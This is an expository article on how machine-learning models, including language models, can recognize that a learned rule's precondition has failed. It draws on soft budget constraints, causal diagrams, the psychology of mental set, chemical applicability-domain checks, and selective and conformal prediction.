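# Teaching AI systems to recognize when a learned rule no longer applies

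## Rules, the conditions they rest on, and two ways to err

A machine-learning model finds regularities in past cases and applies them to new ones. Such a regularity is a *learned rule*, or heuristic, and most learned rules hold only while something in the world keeps them true. For example, companies' spending follows their revenue because most companies have little else to spend. This dependence on revenue is the rule's *structural precondition*, a fact about how causes and effects connect in a case, without which the rule does not work there. Recognizing when a precondition has failed is an old problem in psychology and artificial intelligence. It has become a practical one now that people ask large language models, the systems behind chatbots, everyday questions about budgets and contracts.

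### A company that stops living on its revenue

Suppose a model has learned from the accounts of several thousand self-funding companies that a company's spending next year will be about 0.9 times its revenue this year. One company has revenue of 100 million, so by the rule it should spend 90 million. But a new owner buys the company and agrees to cover its losses, and it spends 400 million the next year.

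Everything in the company's file looked ordinary compared with the rest of the data, including its revenue of 100 million, its headcount and its sector. But the rule worked for the other companies because revenue limited what they could spend, which was no longer true of this company after the takeover.

Economists call this arrangement a *soft budget constraint*. In *The Soft Budget Constraint*, Kornai (1986) explains that the constraint softens when a firm no longer has to keep its spending in line with its earnings because another institution, typically the state, will pay the excess. His main cases were firms in Hungary, Yugoslavia and China, which governments kept in business with subsidies, tax exemptions and easy credit. In the example, a wealthy private owner pays the excess.

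In Kornai's account, the more likely a firm thinks a rescue is, the softer its budget constraint. The precondition of the spending rule can therefore fail partly, and it can fail before any money moves, since managers who expect a rescue may already overspend. Kornai notes in a later overview, *Soft budget constraint*, that single bailouts do not by themselves produce the syndrome, so a past rescue does not settle whether the rule applies. An owner's stated policy is not much more reliable as a guide. According to Roland (2018), in *Soft Budget Constraint*, economists after Kornai have mostly understood the idea as a problem of commitment, in which an investor would like to rule out a bailout but ends up paying for one anyway. To judge whether the rule applies, a forecaster therefore has to ask who would pay if the company overspent, which cannot be read from any single line in the accounts.

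Economists have also disagreed about what kind of statement a budget constraint is. Vahabi (2016), in *The Soft Budget Constraint*, contrasts Robert Clower, who treats it as a universal postulate of rational planning, with Kornai, who treats it as an empirical regularity that depends on particular institutions. The model in the example applies a regularity of the kind Kornai describes as if it held everywhere, as Clower's postulate would.

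### The same change as a causal diagram

A causal diagram makes it easier to say exactly what the takeover altered. The diagram consists of variables and arrows, and an arrow from one variable to another means that the first is a direct cause of the second. Behind the arrows into each variable stands a *mechanism*, the process by which the variable's direct causes set its value. For a self-funding company an arrow runs from revenue to spending, and the mechanism is roughly

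spending = 0.9 × revenue + U,

where U stands for everything else that nudges spending up or down a little. For the company with the new owner, the arrow from revenue has gone. An arrow from the owner's budget has replaced it, and the mechanism is simply

spending = the owner's budget.

The rest of the diagram stays the same. Customers and prices still determine revenue, so a rule that forecasts revenue from orders should work as well after the takeover as before. A forecaster who knows which mechanism changed can keep relying on the others.

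Both companies fit into one larger diagram with an extra variable, "who covers the losses", that determines which of the two formulas applies. This variable had the same value throughout the model's data, so the model could not have learned from those data that the formula depends on it. Data on ten thousand more self-funding companies would not have helped.

An *intervention* sets a variable from outside, overriding that variable's own mechanism and leaving all the others alone. Someone who observes that a self-funding company spent 400 million can infer that its revenue the year before was around 444 million. But someone who orders a company to spend 400 million neither learns anything about its past revenue nor changes it, because revenue affects spending and not the reverse. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes such an order as do(spending = 400). The takeover is close to an intervention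 of this kind.

Interventions also show what it means for the link to be missing. Give a self-funding company an extra 10 million in revenue and it will spend about 9 million more. Give the same sum to the company with the generous owner and its spending stays at 400 million. (The same diagrams support a formal theory of which causal relations carry over from one population to another.)

### Unfamiliar inputs, uncertain answers and changed mechanisms

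A model can go wrong on a new case for several reasons, and a safeguard against one may do nothing about another. Suppose a model is applied to a company with revenue of 300 billion, when no company in its training data had more than 1 billion. The rule it learned may or may not hold at that size, but comparing the company with the training data would at least show that the input is unfamiliar.

Another difficulty arises when the input is familiar but the answer is uncertain. Suppose the data include hundreds of film studios with ordinary revenues, and that they spend anywhere from 0.4 to 1.5 times revenue depending on whether a big production is under way. A well-built model would give a wide range for a studio's spending.

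The company with the new owner sets off neither alarm, even though the mechanism behind its spending has changed. Its figures are in the middle of the data, so the input looks familiar. Nearly every past company with similar figures spent close to 90 million, so the model predicts 90 million with a narrow range.

If the input doesn't mention the takeover, better analysis of the recorded figures cannot help. Suppose a second company has an identical file but no new owner. Any procedure that uses only the file must give both companies the same forecast. If the company that was taken over will spend 400 million and the other 90 million, the two errors add up to at least 310 million whatever the forecast is. The missing fact has to come from outside the file, such as from another column, a news report, or a question to somebody who knows. But if the text that a user gives to a language model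 mentions the takeover, the input does distinguish the two companies, and a model that still forecasts 90 million for the first has failed to use that information.

Once a model has grounds to doubt the precondition, it can use another rule, such as taking the owner's published budget as the forecast. If no other rule fits, it can *abstain*, which means not giving a definite answer. It can do this by asking who pays if the company makes a loss. It can also name the missing fact and give a conditional answer, such as about 90 million if the company still covers its own costs, and otherwise whatever the owner has budgeted. Or it can say only that it does not know, which is honest but gives the user the least to work with.

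### Water jars, rowboats and a broken leg

Long before anyone trained a language model, psychologists were studying people's attachment to rules that had stopped working. In 1942 Abraham Luchins published experiments in which people had to measure out an amount of water with three jars. In a typical problem, jars A, B and C hold 21, 127 and 3 units and the target is 100. The solution is to fill B, then pour off A once and C twice (B − A − 2C). After a run of problems with that solution, people were given one that looked just like them, with jars of 28, 76 and 3 units and a target of 25. The practised formula gives 42 here, and many people miss the easier solution that works, A − C. Luchins called the effect *Einstellung*, or mental set.

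The effect also appears outside arithmetic. Shulman (1951), in *On Some Factors Influencing Mechanization in Problem Solving*, recounts that Luchins also gave schoolchildren a series of paper mazes. In the first six, a long zig-zag path led to the goal, and in the ninth, only a short straight path did. Shulman also fairly objects to part of the evidence. Luchins's series included problems that both the long and the short method solve, and he counted use of the long method there as a sign of mental set. But a practised person loses only seconds by using the long method, and might lose more by looking for a shortcut. Sticking to a rule that still gives the right answer is hardly an error, so the more informative problems are those where the rule gives a wrong answer.

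Crooks and McNeil (2009), in *Increased Practice with “Set” Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task*, tested how the amount of practice affects that problem. They randomly assigned 81 undergraduates to solve 0, 1, 5, 10, 20 or 40 practice problems before it. With no practice, 95% solved it. Everyone did after 5 or 10 practice problems, but only 75% did after 20 and 43% after 40. The exact percentages are unreliable because the groups were small, and the downward trend was barely statistically significant. Students in the 40-problem group solved 98% of the practice problems correctly and had become quick at them, so they would have done very well on a test of familiar problems. They also had every number they needed in front of them, as a language model does when the takeover is in its prompt.

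Listing and checking all of a rule's conditions is hard because, however long the list grows, anyone can think of another. John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, recognized this early and called it the *qualification problem*. His example was crossing a river by rowboat, which requires oars and rowlocks that are unbroken and fit each other, and a boat that doesn't leak. A rule that demanded proof of every such condition would be nearly impossible to use. The spending rule has the same problem. It fails if an owner covers the costs, and it might also fail because of a court order that freezes the company's accounts or a merger halfway through the year. Everyday questions also leave conditions unstated. Someone might ask a chatbot whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash without mentioning that the car has to get there.

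McCarthy's proposed solution, *circumscription*, was a formal way of jumping to a conclusion. A reasoner assumes that nothing is wrong with the boat unless the known facts imply that something is. If it then learns that the oars are missing, it withdraws the conclusion that the boat will do. In ordinary logic, a new premise never removes a conclusion that already followed. Circumscription spares the reasoner an endless checklist, but the reasoner still has to recognize that a given fact counts as something wrong. This is easy with missing oars but harder with "The new owner will cover losses," which sounds like good news and does not mention spending.

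The psychologist Paul Meehl considered when to overrule a formula in a 1954 book that compared expert judgment with statistical prediction. If a formula predicts that a man will almost surely go to the cinema tonight, but we learn that he has just broken his leg, it is sensible to drop the formula, because the accident decides the case and is too rare for the formula to include. Experts have the advantage of being able to notice such exceptions, but Meehl warned that they see too many. When they are free to overrule a formula, they lose more accuracy on the false exceptions than they gain on the real ones.

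Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, later gathered 136 studies that compared human judgment with a formula on questions from medical diagnosis to bankruptcy. The formula did clearly better in 64 studies, the two were about equal in another 64, and the human judges did better in 8. In most of the studies, the judges had all the information the formula used and more. In one, college counselors interviewed each student and looked at an eight-page personal record before predicting the student's grades. An equation using only an aptitude score and the high school record predicted women's grades as well as the counselors did, and men's grades better.

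Broken legs would turn up in that extra information, but it generally did not give the judges an advantage. The 8 exceptions had no obvious feature in common, so they do not identify a field where judgment reliably beats a formula. These results support Meehl's warning only indirectly, because competing with a formula is not quite the same as seeing its answer and deciding whether to overrule it.

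### Missed and false exceptions

Luchins and Meehl described opposite errors. A *missed exception* is applying a rule although its precondition has failed, as when the model forecasts 90 million for the company with the generous owner. A *false exception* is setting the rule aside although its precondition holds, as when a model drops the rule because a company has a new owner, even though that owner does not intend to pay for anything. Some papers call these errors under-activation and over-activation.

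It is easy to avoid either error alone. A model that always applies the rule commits no false exceptions, and one that never applies it misses none. The difficulty is to keep both low, and it grows when real exceptions are rare. Suppose that 20 companies in 1,000 have an owner who covers losses, and that a checking procedure catches 90% of these while wrongly flagging 10% of the rest:

| | Owner covers losses (20) | Company pays its own way (980) |
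|---|---|---|
| Rule applied | 2 missed exceptions | 882 correct |
| Rule set aside | 18 correct | 98 false exceptions |

Only 18 of the 116 companies the procedure flags, about 16%, are real exceptions, even though the procedure sounds accurate. Whether to use it depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If both do equal harm, Meehl's advice to stay with the formula is right, because the procedure makes 100 errors and blind use of the rule makes 20. If a missed exception does ten times as much harm as a false one, the procedure is better, with 118 units of harm against 200 for blind use of the rule. In general, if a missed exception does harm M, a false one does harm F, and the probability that the precondition has failed is p, setting the rule aside does less expected harm when p is greater than F / (M + F). At ten to one that threshold is about 9%, so a model may be right to drop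 a rule that probably still holds.

The harm from a false exception depends on what the model does instead of applying the rule. Asking the user a short question may do very little harm, while refusing to forecast may do as much as a bad forecast. Abstention also makes accuracy harder to compare. Grove and Meehl left out comparisons in which clinicians could reserve judgment while the formula had to predict for everyone, since the clinicians might have won merely by skipping the hard cases. The earliest study they describe, which the sociologist Ernest Burgess published in 1928, had that imbalance. Burgess predicted the outcomes of 3,000 Illinois parolees by counting how many of 21 factors were in each one's favor. Three prison psychiatrists, who left a sizable fraction of the cases undecided, were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole and much worse at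 predicting who would fail.

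## Checking whether a case resembles the training data

One precaution against misusing a learned rule is to compare each new case with the cases the rule came from, and to distrust the prediction if they differ too much. Chemists have worked this idea out in detail for models called *quantitative structure–activity relationships*, or QSARs, which predict a substance's properties, such as toxicity or solubility, from its molecular structure. Laboratory tests are slow and expensive, so regulators sometimes accept QSAR predictions instead, and they need a way to tell which ones to accept. A model's *applicability domain* is the range of cases for which they can treat its predictions as reliable.

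### What regulators ask of a model

In 2004 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that now has 38 member countries, agreed on five principles for validating these models. A model should come with:

1. a defined endpoint, meaning a clear statement of the property it predicts
2. an unambiguous algorithm, so that others can reproduce its predictions
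3. a defined domain of applicability
4. appropriate measures of its fit, its robustness and its accuracy on new data
5. a mechanistic interpretation, if possible

The OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2023), a guide for regulators, defines a model's domain as the range of chemical structures and predicted values in which the model has a given reliability. A domain therefore has no single true boundary. It shrinks if a regulator demands more reliability, and a developer can usually report better accuracy by drawing it more narrowly.

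The definition should account for five aspects of a substance. The right-hand column below gives a rough counterpart of each for the rule that a company's spending follows its revenue.

| Aspect | Question about a chemical | Question about a company |
|---|---|---|
| Parametric | Are its numerical properties, such as its weight, within the range of the training data? | Is its revenue within the range? |
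| Structural | Did the fragments that make up its molecules occur in the training data? | Did its sector and legal form occur? |
| Mechanistic | Does it act in the same way as the training substances? | Does revenue limit what it can spend? |
| Metabolic | Does the body turn it into something else? | Will it change during the year, for instance through a merger? |
| Response | Is the predicted value within the range of the training data? | Is the forecast within the range of past spending? |

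Software can compare a substance's numerical properties, fragments and predicted values with the training data. Comparing mechanism and metabolism is harder because it requires knowledge of what the substance does. For example, ethylene glycol, an antifreeze, and propylene glycol, a food additive, differ by only one carbon atom and two hydrogens. The body turns ethylene glycol into acids that damage the kidneys, but it turns propylene glycol mostly into lactic acid, which it also produces normally.

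The OECD wants assessors to examine each prediction as well as the model, since even a valid model can produce unacceptable predictions. They should confirm that the input is correct, that the substance is within the model's domain, that the prediction is reliable and that it answers the regulator's question. Suppose a model predicts that a substance will not cause a skin allergy, but chemists know that the substance binds to proteins, which is how such allergies can start. Whoever submits the prediction then has to explain why it should still be accepted.

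Developers can also list classes of substance for which nobody should use the model, even when all of a substance's numbers are in range. A similar note on the spending model, "not for companies whose owner covers their losses", would deal with the takeover completely. But someone has to think of each exception first, and as McCarthy's rowboat example showed, the list of possible exceptions is endless.

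### Measuring the distance from the data

The OECD does not prescribe a way to calculate the domain. *Scikit-fingerprints* (Adamczyk and Staniszewski, 2026) presents a software library for chemists that includes 11 methods. Most use ranges, distances or densities.

The simplest method is a *range check*, which records the minimum and maximum of every column in the training data and accepts a new case only if each value lies within its column's range. This lets through combinations that never occurred, such as the largest headcount with the smallest revenue. The *convex hull*, the smallest shape without dents that encloses all the training cases, is a tighter boundary, but it can also contain large empty regions. Schultz, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models*, give the example of data points arranged in a circle,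 where the convex hull includes the entire empty middle.

*Leverage* measures how far a case lies from the centre of the training data, allowing for how widely the data spread in each direction. Khurshid, Loganathan and Duvinage (2024), in *Comparative Evaluation of Applicability Domain Definition Methods for Regression Models*, give the formula as

h = xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x,

where X is the table of training data, with one row per case, and x is the new case. If the model has a constant term and a single input, this becomes

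h = 1/n + (x − mean)² / S,

where n is the number of training cases and S is the sum of their squared distances from the mean. The average leverage of the training cases is p/n, where p is the number of coefficients in the model. A common convention is to issue a warning when a new case has more than three times that, or 3p/n.

To see what leverage makes of the company with the generous owner, suppose the model learned its rule from only 20 self-funding companies. The natural logarithm of their revenue in millions has a mean of 5.0, and S is 19. The new company's revenue of 100 million has a logarithm of 4.6, so

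h = 1/20 + (4.6 − 5.0)² / 19 ≈ 0.06.

With two coefficients, the warning threshold is 3 × 2/20 = 0.30. The company passes easily, as would any other with revenue between about 17 million and 1.3 billion.

Because leverage depends on the distance from the centre, it can miss a case that falls into a gap between two clusters. *Nearest-neighbour* checks avoid this by measuring the distance to the closest training cases. Khurshid and colleagues use the five closest and compare several ways of combining them into one number. One is the average distance. Another is to draw an arrow from the new case to each neighbour and take the length of the average arrow. The arrows nearly cancel out if the neighbours surround the case, but the average arrow is long if they all lie on one side, which means the case is at the edge of the data.

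Chemists often measure the closeness of two molecules by their *fingerprints*. A typical fingerprint is a long row of zeros and ones in which each position records whether some fragment occurs in the molecule. If one molecule has a ones, another has b, and they share c of them, their *Tanimoto similarity* is

T = c / (a + b − c).

If two molecules' fingerprints have 40 and 42 ones and share 38 of them, their similarity is 38/44, or about 0.86. Similarity ranges from 0 for fingerprints that share no ones to 1 for identical fingerprints.

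A nearest-neighbour check can still accept a case because of one stray training case beside it. Schultz and colleagues instead estimate how densely the training data fill the area around the new case. Their method, *kernel density estimation*, places a small bump over each training case and adds up the bumps. They then calculate a dissimilarity score,

d = 1 − (density at the new case) / (highest density at any training case).

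The score is 0 where the training data are most crowded and 1 where no bump reaches.

The cutoff for d is based on the model's errors, whereas the leverage threshold depends only on the number of cases and coefficients. To find the cutoff, the researchers repeatedly withhold clusters of similar cases, train the model on the rest and have it predict the withheld ones. A withheld case counts as inside the domain if the model's error on it is smaller than the typical error from always guessing the average. The cutoff is the value of d that best separates the cases inside from those outside, balancing *precision*, the share of accepted cases that belong inside, against *recall*, the share of cases belonging inside that the check accepts.

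### Adding a column for ownership

The company with the new owner passed the leverage check because the data didn't include ownership. Suppose someone adds a column that is 1 if an owner covers the company's losses and 0 otherwise. All 20 training companies have a 0, and the company with the new owner has a 1. A range check flags it because the column's minimum and maximum in the training data are both 0.

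Ordinary leverage is now undefined because a column of zeros leaves XᵀX without an inverse. Software commonly drops columns that never vary or replaces the missing inverse with the pseudoinverse. Either method brings the leverage back to 0.06, so the company passes again even though the decisive fact is now in the data.

Distance and density checks have a related problem. Analysts usually divide each column by its spread to make columns comparable, but the takeover column has no spread. If they leave it unscaled, the takeover adds a difference of 1 in one column, which is easy to miss among many others. Two unrelated companies described by 100 standardized columns are typically about 14.14 units apart, and a difference of 1 in an extra column increases that to 14.18. Schultz and colleagues also warn that density estimates can break down when there are very many columns.

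The range check succeeds here because it flags any new value, but that also makes it prone to false exceptions. It would flag the first company with headquarters in Malta too. With hundreds of columns, many ordinary companies will have at least one new value. We need some idea of the mechanism behind the spending rule to tell that ownership matters to it and the address does not, and none of these measures contains that information.

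These comparisons are also limited to what somebody has recorded. Khurshid and colleagues developed theirs with vaccine production in mind, where a model at the drug company GSK predicts a batch's yield from sensor readings such as temperature, pressure and dissolved oxygen. A change in raw materials can make the predictions less accurate, and if it doesn't change the readings, no comparison of readings will detect it. The same problem occurs in chemistry with *stereoisomers*, molecules whose atoms have the same bonds but a different arrangement in space. As Toney, Farnood and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physics-Based Molecular Fingerprints from Spectral Graph Theory Provide Efficient Geometry-Aware Measures*, fingerprints that record only the bonds are identical for such molecules. Their Tanimoto similarity is then 1, even if their properties differ.

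### How much worse predictions get with distance

Distance from the training data loosely predicts error. In *ToxLens*, Strømme, de Sá and Ascher (2026) tested a neural network that predicts 11 kinds of toxicity. They divided the test molecules into quarters by Tanimoto similarity to the closest training molecule. They measured accuracy by AUROC, the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen toxic molecule higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. The average AUROC was 0.77 in the least similar quarter and 0.86 in the most similar. The average gap between the model's probabilities and the observed frequencies was also smaller close to the training data, at 0.08 instead of 0.13.

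So the model put 23% of pairs in the wrong order far from its training data, and 14% close to it. The effect of similarity also varied with the kind of toxicity. For one test of binding to the oestrogen receptor, the AUROC rose from 0.71 to 0.96 across the quarters, but for damage to bacterial DNA it barely changed. Some of this variation is probably chance, since a quarter could contain very few toxic molecules. Strømme and colleagues also removed near-duplicates and kept clusters of related molecules together when they separated training from test data, so even the most similar quarter was not extremely similar to the training data. They advise against treating similarity as a rule for judging a single molecule. Khurshid and colleagues make the same point about all such measures, which track accuracy only on average.

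The density method had more impressive results, but some of them are easy to misread. Schultz and colleagues tried it on 20 combinations of a data set and a type of model, mostly for predicting properties of materials. They scored each cutoff by the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and the score exceeded 0.7 in 18 of the 20. But in 7 of the 20, the chosen cutoff accepted almost every case. With one model for superconductors, for example, 62% of the withheld cases belonged inside the domain, so accepting nearly all of them gave a precision of 0.62, a recall of 1.00 and a score of 0.77, even though the cutoff screened out almost nothing. The method did much better with groups of cases at similar distances, where it separated good groups from bad ones perfectly in 16 of the 20 combinations. Schultz and colleagues acknowledge that the grouping and the choice of cutoff may have made that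 result look better than it was. They also found that models' estimates of their own uncertainty tend to get worse far from the data, which is a problem for any method that relies on confidence to decide when to answer.

How well this check works depends largely on how similarity is measured. Toney and colleagues ranked test molecules by their distance to the nearest training molecule, using several distance measures, and checked whether predictions for the nearest ones had smaller errors. Distances between molecular fingerprints helped modestly. The most useful distance was between the trained network's internal representations of the molecules, which reflect the features that mattered for its predictions in training. Using these representations is an advantage only when the training data contain the relevant variation, which the accounts of 20 self-funding companies do not.

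### When close neighbours behave differently

All these checks rely on similar cases behaving alike, which chemists call the *similar property principle*. A *property cliff* is an exception in which two molecules have similar structures but very different properties. The two glycols form a property cliff for toxicity. Near a cliff, a similarity check gives false reassurance because the close neighbour that makes a prediction look safe also biases the prediction toward the wrong value.

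Standard tests tend to hide the problem. An average error mixes the few molecules at cliffs with the many elsewhere, and a random division of the data often puts both molecules of a pair into the training set. Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Molecular Similarity Works*, designed a procedure called CliffSplit to expose it. They give each pair of molecules a score,

C = s^α × r^β,

where s is the similarity of the two structures and r, between 0 and 1, ranks the difference in their property among all pairs. The exponents α and β set how much each factor counts. The highest-scoring pairs become the cliffs.

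CliffSplit then divides the molecules so that no cliff pair lies entirely in the test set and as many pairs as possible are split between the training and test sets. It sorts the test molecules into four groups by the most severe cliff connecting each one to a training molecule. The main result is the ratio of the average error in the most severe group to that in the mildest.

Hu and colleagues applied this to five models and three electronic properties of molecules in QM9, a collection of about 134,000 small organic molecules. In all 15 combinations, the error was higher in the most severe group, by 15% to 160%. In the worst combination, it rose from 11 to 29 thousandths of an electronvolt, a difference that the overall average of 19 does not show. In a set of 4,200 molecules with measurements of lipophilicity (how readily they dissolve in fat rather than water), the increase was 37% to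 79%. The pattern did not hold in a set of about 640 molecules, where three of the five models did better on the most severe group, but that set had too few cliffs to conclude much.

The QM9 results are weaker evidence about near-identical molecules than they seem. Half of the test molecules had a training neighbour with a Tanimoto similarity of about 0.58 or more, which is moderately close. But the pairs that counted as cliffs had average similarities of only 0.04 to 0.11, depending on the severity group. The score must have mainly picked out pairs with large differences in the property, so part of the extra error may come from molecules with unusual values, which are hard to predict anyway. The lipophilicity pairs, with average similarities of 0.66 to 0.78, fit the idea of a cliff much better, and they show the effect clearly.

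Hu and colleagues also propose a partial remedy, CliffLoss, which makes errors near cliffs count for more during training. Ordinary training of such a model minimizes its average error. CliffLoss adds a second term:

loss = average of |errorᵢ| + λ × average of (sᵢ × |errorᵢ|).

Here sᵢ is a severity score for molecule i, which is high if similar molecules in the training data have very different values. During training, the weight λ rises when the model's error on a separate validation set is much higher for the most severe group than for the mildest, and falls as the gap closes. For one model of lipophilicity, CliffLoss reduced the ratio between the two groups' errors from 1.78 to 1.25 and the overall error by 9.7%. For the model with the widest gap on QM9, the ratio fell less, from 2.59 to 2.27.

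CliffLoss changes only how a model learns, so it doesn't warn users who later ask for a prediction near a cliff. It also needs training data from both sides of the cliff. If chemists have measured both glycols, a model can learn that the extra carbon atom matters. The spending data come from only one side, since all 20 companies paid their own costs.

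## Answering only when confident enough

A model can estimate how likely its answer is to be right and abstain if the estimate is too low, instead of comparing the new case with the training data. Researchers call this *selective prediction*. It works well on cases of the kind the model learned from. It is much less reliable after a mechanism has changed, and for some changes there is a short proof that it cannot work.

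### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow, who studied machines that read printed characters, worked out how confident a model should be before it answers. Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing and abstaining costs c. If the model's best answer has probability p of being right, answering costs 1 − p on average, and abstaining costs c for certain. Answering is at least as good when 1 − p ≤ c, so the model should answer when

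p ≥ 1 − c.

If the penalty is 1 for an error and c = 0.2 for abstaining, the model should answer when it is at least 80% likely to be right. With only two possible answers, the likelier one has at least a 50% chance of being right, so the model should never abstain if c is above 0.5. This threshold differs a little from the earlier one for setting a rule aside, F / (M + F), because setting a rule aside did harm only if the rule held, whereas abstaining incurs the penalty c whether or not the model's answer would have been right.

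*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the model does not need an exact estimate of p. The estimate only has to fall on the correct side of the threshold. With a threshold of 0.8, the model makes the same decision whether p is 0.88 or 0.96.

### Coverage and selective risk

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, describe a *selective classifier* as a pair of functions, f and g. For an input x, f(x) is the model's answer, and g(x) is 1 if the model should give that answer and 0 if it should abstain. Usually g compares a confidence score with a threshold. Two numbers then describe the model's performance:

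coverage = probability that g(x) = 1

selective risk = probability that f(x) is wrong, given that g(x) = 1.

Suppose a model predicts, for each of 100 companies, whether it will spend more than 100 million next year. The table shows what might happen at four thresholds. The last column gives the total penalty, counting 1 for each error and 0.2 for each abstention.

| Confidence threshold | Answers | Wrong answers | Coverage | Selective risk | Total cost |
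|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 40 | 1 | 40% | 2.5% | 13 |
| 0.80 | 70 | 5 | 70% | 7.1% | 11 |
| 0.60 | 90 | 11 | 90% | 12.2% | 13 |
| 0.50 (always answer) | 100 | 16 | 100% | 16.0% | 16 |

The threshold that minimizes expected loss is 0.80, as Chow's rule predicts. In 2010, Ran El-Yaniv and Yair Wiener described the trade-off between risk and coverage with a *risk–coverage curve*, which plots selective risk against coverage as the threshold varies. Someone who cannot assign a penalty to abstention can still use the curve. According to *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024), the usual choices are to set a maximum acceptable risk and maximize coverage, or to fix the coverage and minimize risk.

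Geifman and El-Yaniv set the acceptable error rate in advance, then search for a confidence threshold that meets it. They use labelled examples that the model did not train on, sorted by confidence. For each threshold they try, they count the errors among the examples above it and calculate an upper limit on the true error rate. This limit is the error rate at which so few errors would have only a small probability, δ. Because they try several thresholds, they divide δ among them.

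One test used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, and a network that misclassified about 6.5% of pictures when it answered every time. The confidence score was the network's largest output. With a risk limit of 1% and δ = 0.001, the network answered for 78.6% of the test pictures and got 0.92% of those wrong. The guarantee holds only if future pictures come from the same source as the labelled ones.

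### A guarantee with its own precondition

*Conformal prediction* is a family of methods that turn any model's scores into guarantees without assuming much about the model. *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (2024) applies it to language models, using agreement among several sampled answers as the measure of confidence. The developer chooses an acceptable error rate α and collects n *calibration questions* with known answers. The threshold is then the lowest one at which

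(wrong answers given to calibration questions + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

With 999 calibration questions and α = 5%, the model may give at most 49 wrong answers to them.

The proof relies on *exchangeability*, which means that every ordering of the calibration questions and the new question is equally probable. If we knew which of the n + 1 answers were wrong, we could choose a threshold at which the model answers at most a share α of the questions wrongly. Since the new question is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, the model would answer it wrongly with probability at most α. We don't yet know whether the new answer is wrong, so the formula adds 1 as if it were. This can only raise the threshold, and a higher threshold never adds wrong answers.

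This error rate is measured over all questions, including those on which the model abstains. If a model answers 20% of questions and gives wrong answers to 5% of all questions, a quarter of its answers are wrong. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) instead bounds the probability that the model is right when it answers, again assuming exchangeability.

Such guarantees are also averages over all kinds of cases. If 20 companies in 1,000 have an owner who covers their losses, a model can be wrong about all 20 and still have an error rate of only 2%. Like the spending rule, the guarantees also have a precondition, which is that new cases must be exchangeable with the calibration data. If the calibration data contain only self-funding companies and the new company is not one, there is no guarantee.

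Srivastava and Kassetty (2026), in *Abstention Spends Its Budget on Local Label Variance More Than on Novelty*, measured what happens when that precondition fails. Their model predicted a range for each molecule's lipophilicity, and conformal calibration was supposed to make 90% of the ranges contain the measured value. All the test molecules had core structures absent from the training data. Only 84.1% of the ranges contained the measured value when the calibration molecules shared their cores with the training data, compared with 90.4% when the calibration molecules also had new cores. Both results used the same kind of model and the same test molecules. Calibrating this second way requires laboratory measurements of the new kind of molecule, which a chemist may not have. In a second task, predicting whether molecules pass from the blood into the brain, the guarantee held with either calibration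 set.

Calibration widened every range by the same amount, so it also did not change which molecules the model was least sure about. The width of a molecule's range was more strongly correlated with how much the values of its closest relatives in the training data varied (0.31) than with how unfamiliar the molecule was (0.18). When Srivastava and Kassetty adjusted each correlation for the other factor, the correlations fell to 0.25 and 0.07. In the earlier example, such a model would abstain more on film studios, whose spending varies a lot, than on companies unlike any it had seen. The two factors are hard to separate completely, though, because the closest relatives of unfamiliar molecules also tend to have more varied values.

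### Why confidence cannot reveal an unrecorded change

Two companies with identical files must get the same forecast and the same confidence score, even if only one of them has a generous owner, because the score is a function κ(x) of everything recorded about a case, x. The model therefore answers for both or abstains for both, whatever the threshold. If it answers, it misses an exception, and if it abstains, it withholds a forecast that would have been right for the self-funding company. Adding randomness doesn't help, because the model would still abstain with the same probability for each company.

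The proof holds for any way of calculating κ, including from a network's largest output, agreement among sampled answers, or distance from the training data. The same limit applies to bigger models and to models trained on more data, as long as the data leave out the deciding fact.

At best, a confidence score is right on average across companies with the same x. If 2% of those companies have a generous owner and the rule works for all the others, the right confidence is 98% for every company in the group. By Chow's rule, the model should answer unless the penalty for abstaining is less than 0.02. This policy is sensible on average but wrong for every company with a generous owner. If takeovers raise the share of generous owners to 30% without changing the recorded figures, the model's confidence stays at 98% until somebody collects new outcomes and recalibrates it.

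### When the deciding fact is recorded but never varied

Adding a column z for ownership gives the two companies different inputs, so the proof no longer applies. But if every company in the training data has z = 0, those data fit two rules equally well:

1. spending = 0.9 × revenue, whatever z is
2. spending = 0.9 × revenue if z = 0, and the owner's budget if z = 1

How a model behaves at z = 1 therefore depends on its design. A decision tree, which predicts by splitting the data on one column after another, cannot split on a column that never varies, so it ignores z and stays as confident as before. In a neural network, the connections from z get no training signal because z is always 0 in training. Unless the training method shrinks unused connections, they keep their random starting values, and setting z to 1 shifts the forecast by an arbitrary amount.

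Several networks with different random starts might therefore disagree about the company, which would be a useful warning. But like the range check, this method would give the same warning for a new value in an irrelevant column, such as the company's address. The designer of a Bayesian model can specify in advance that ownership might have a large effect and that the address probably has a small one. The model will then give a wider range for the company with the new owner. This warning comes from the designer's knowledge of business. A few past companies with z = 1 would also help, and a language model may have learned from its training text that a rich owner can pay a company's bills.

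### What theory can certify

Some guarantees survive even when new inputs differ from the training inputs in arbitrary ways. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, suppose that a learner gets labelled examples from one distribution, P, and unlabelled examples from another, Q, about which they assume nothing. The learner has to produce a classifier and a set of inputs on which to use it. In *PQ learning*, as they call this, the requirement is that with high probability

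(share of P rejected) + (share of Q answered wrongly) ≤ ε.

A learner that rejects everything makes no errors on Q, but it also rejects all of P and so fails the requirement.

Their algorithm, Rejectron, starts by training an ordinary classifier. It then searches for a second classifier that agrees with the first on the training examples but disagrees with it on many of the new ones. The training data give no reason to prefer either, so Rejectron abstains wherever they disagree. It repeats the search until it finds no more such classifiers. With this protection, ε shrinks more slowly as the amount of data grows. If n is the number of examples and d measures how flexible the classifiers are, ε shrinks roughly as √(d/n), compared with d/n for ordinary learning without a shift. With d = 10 and n = 10,000, and leaving out constants and logarithms, that is about 3% instead of 0.1%.

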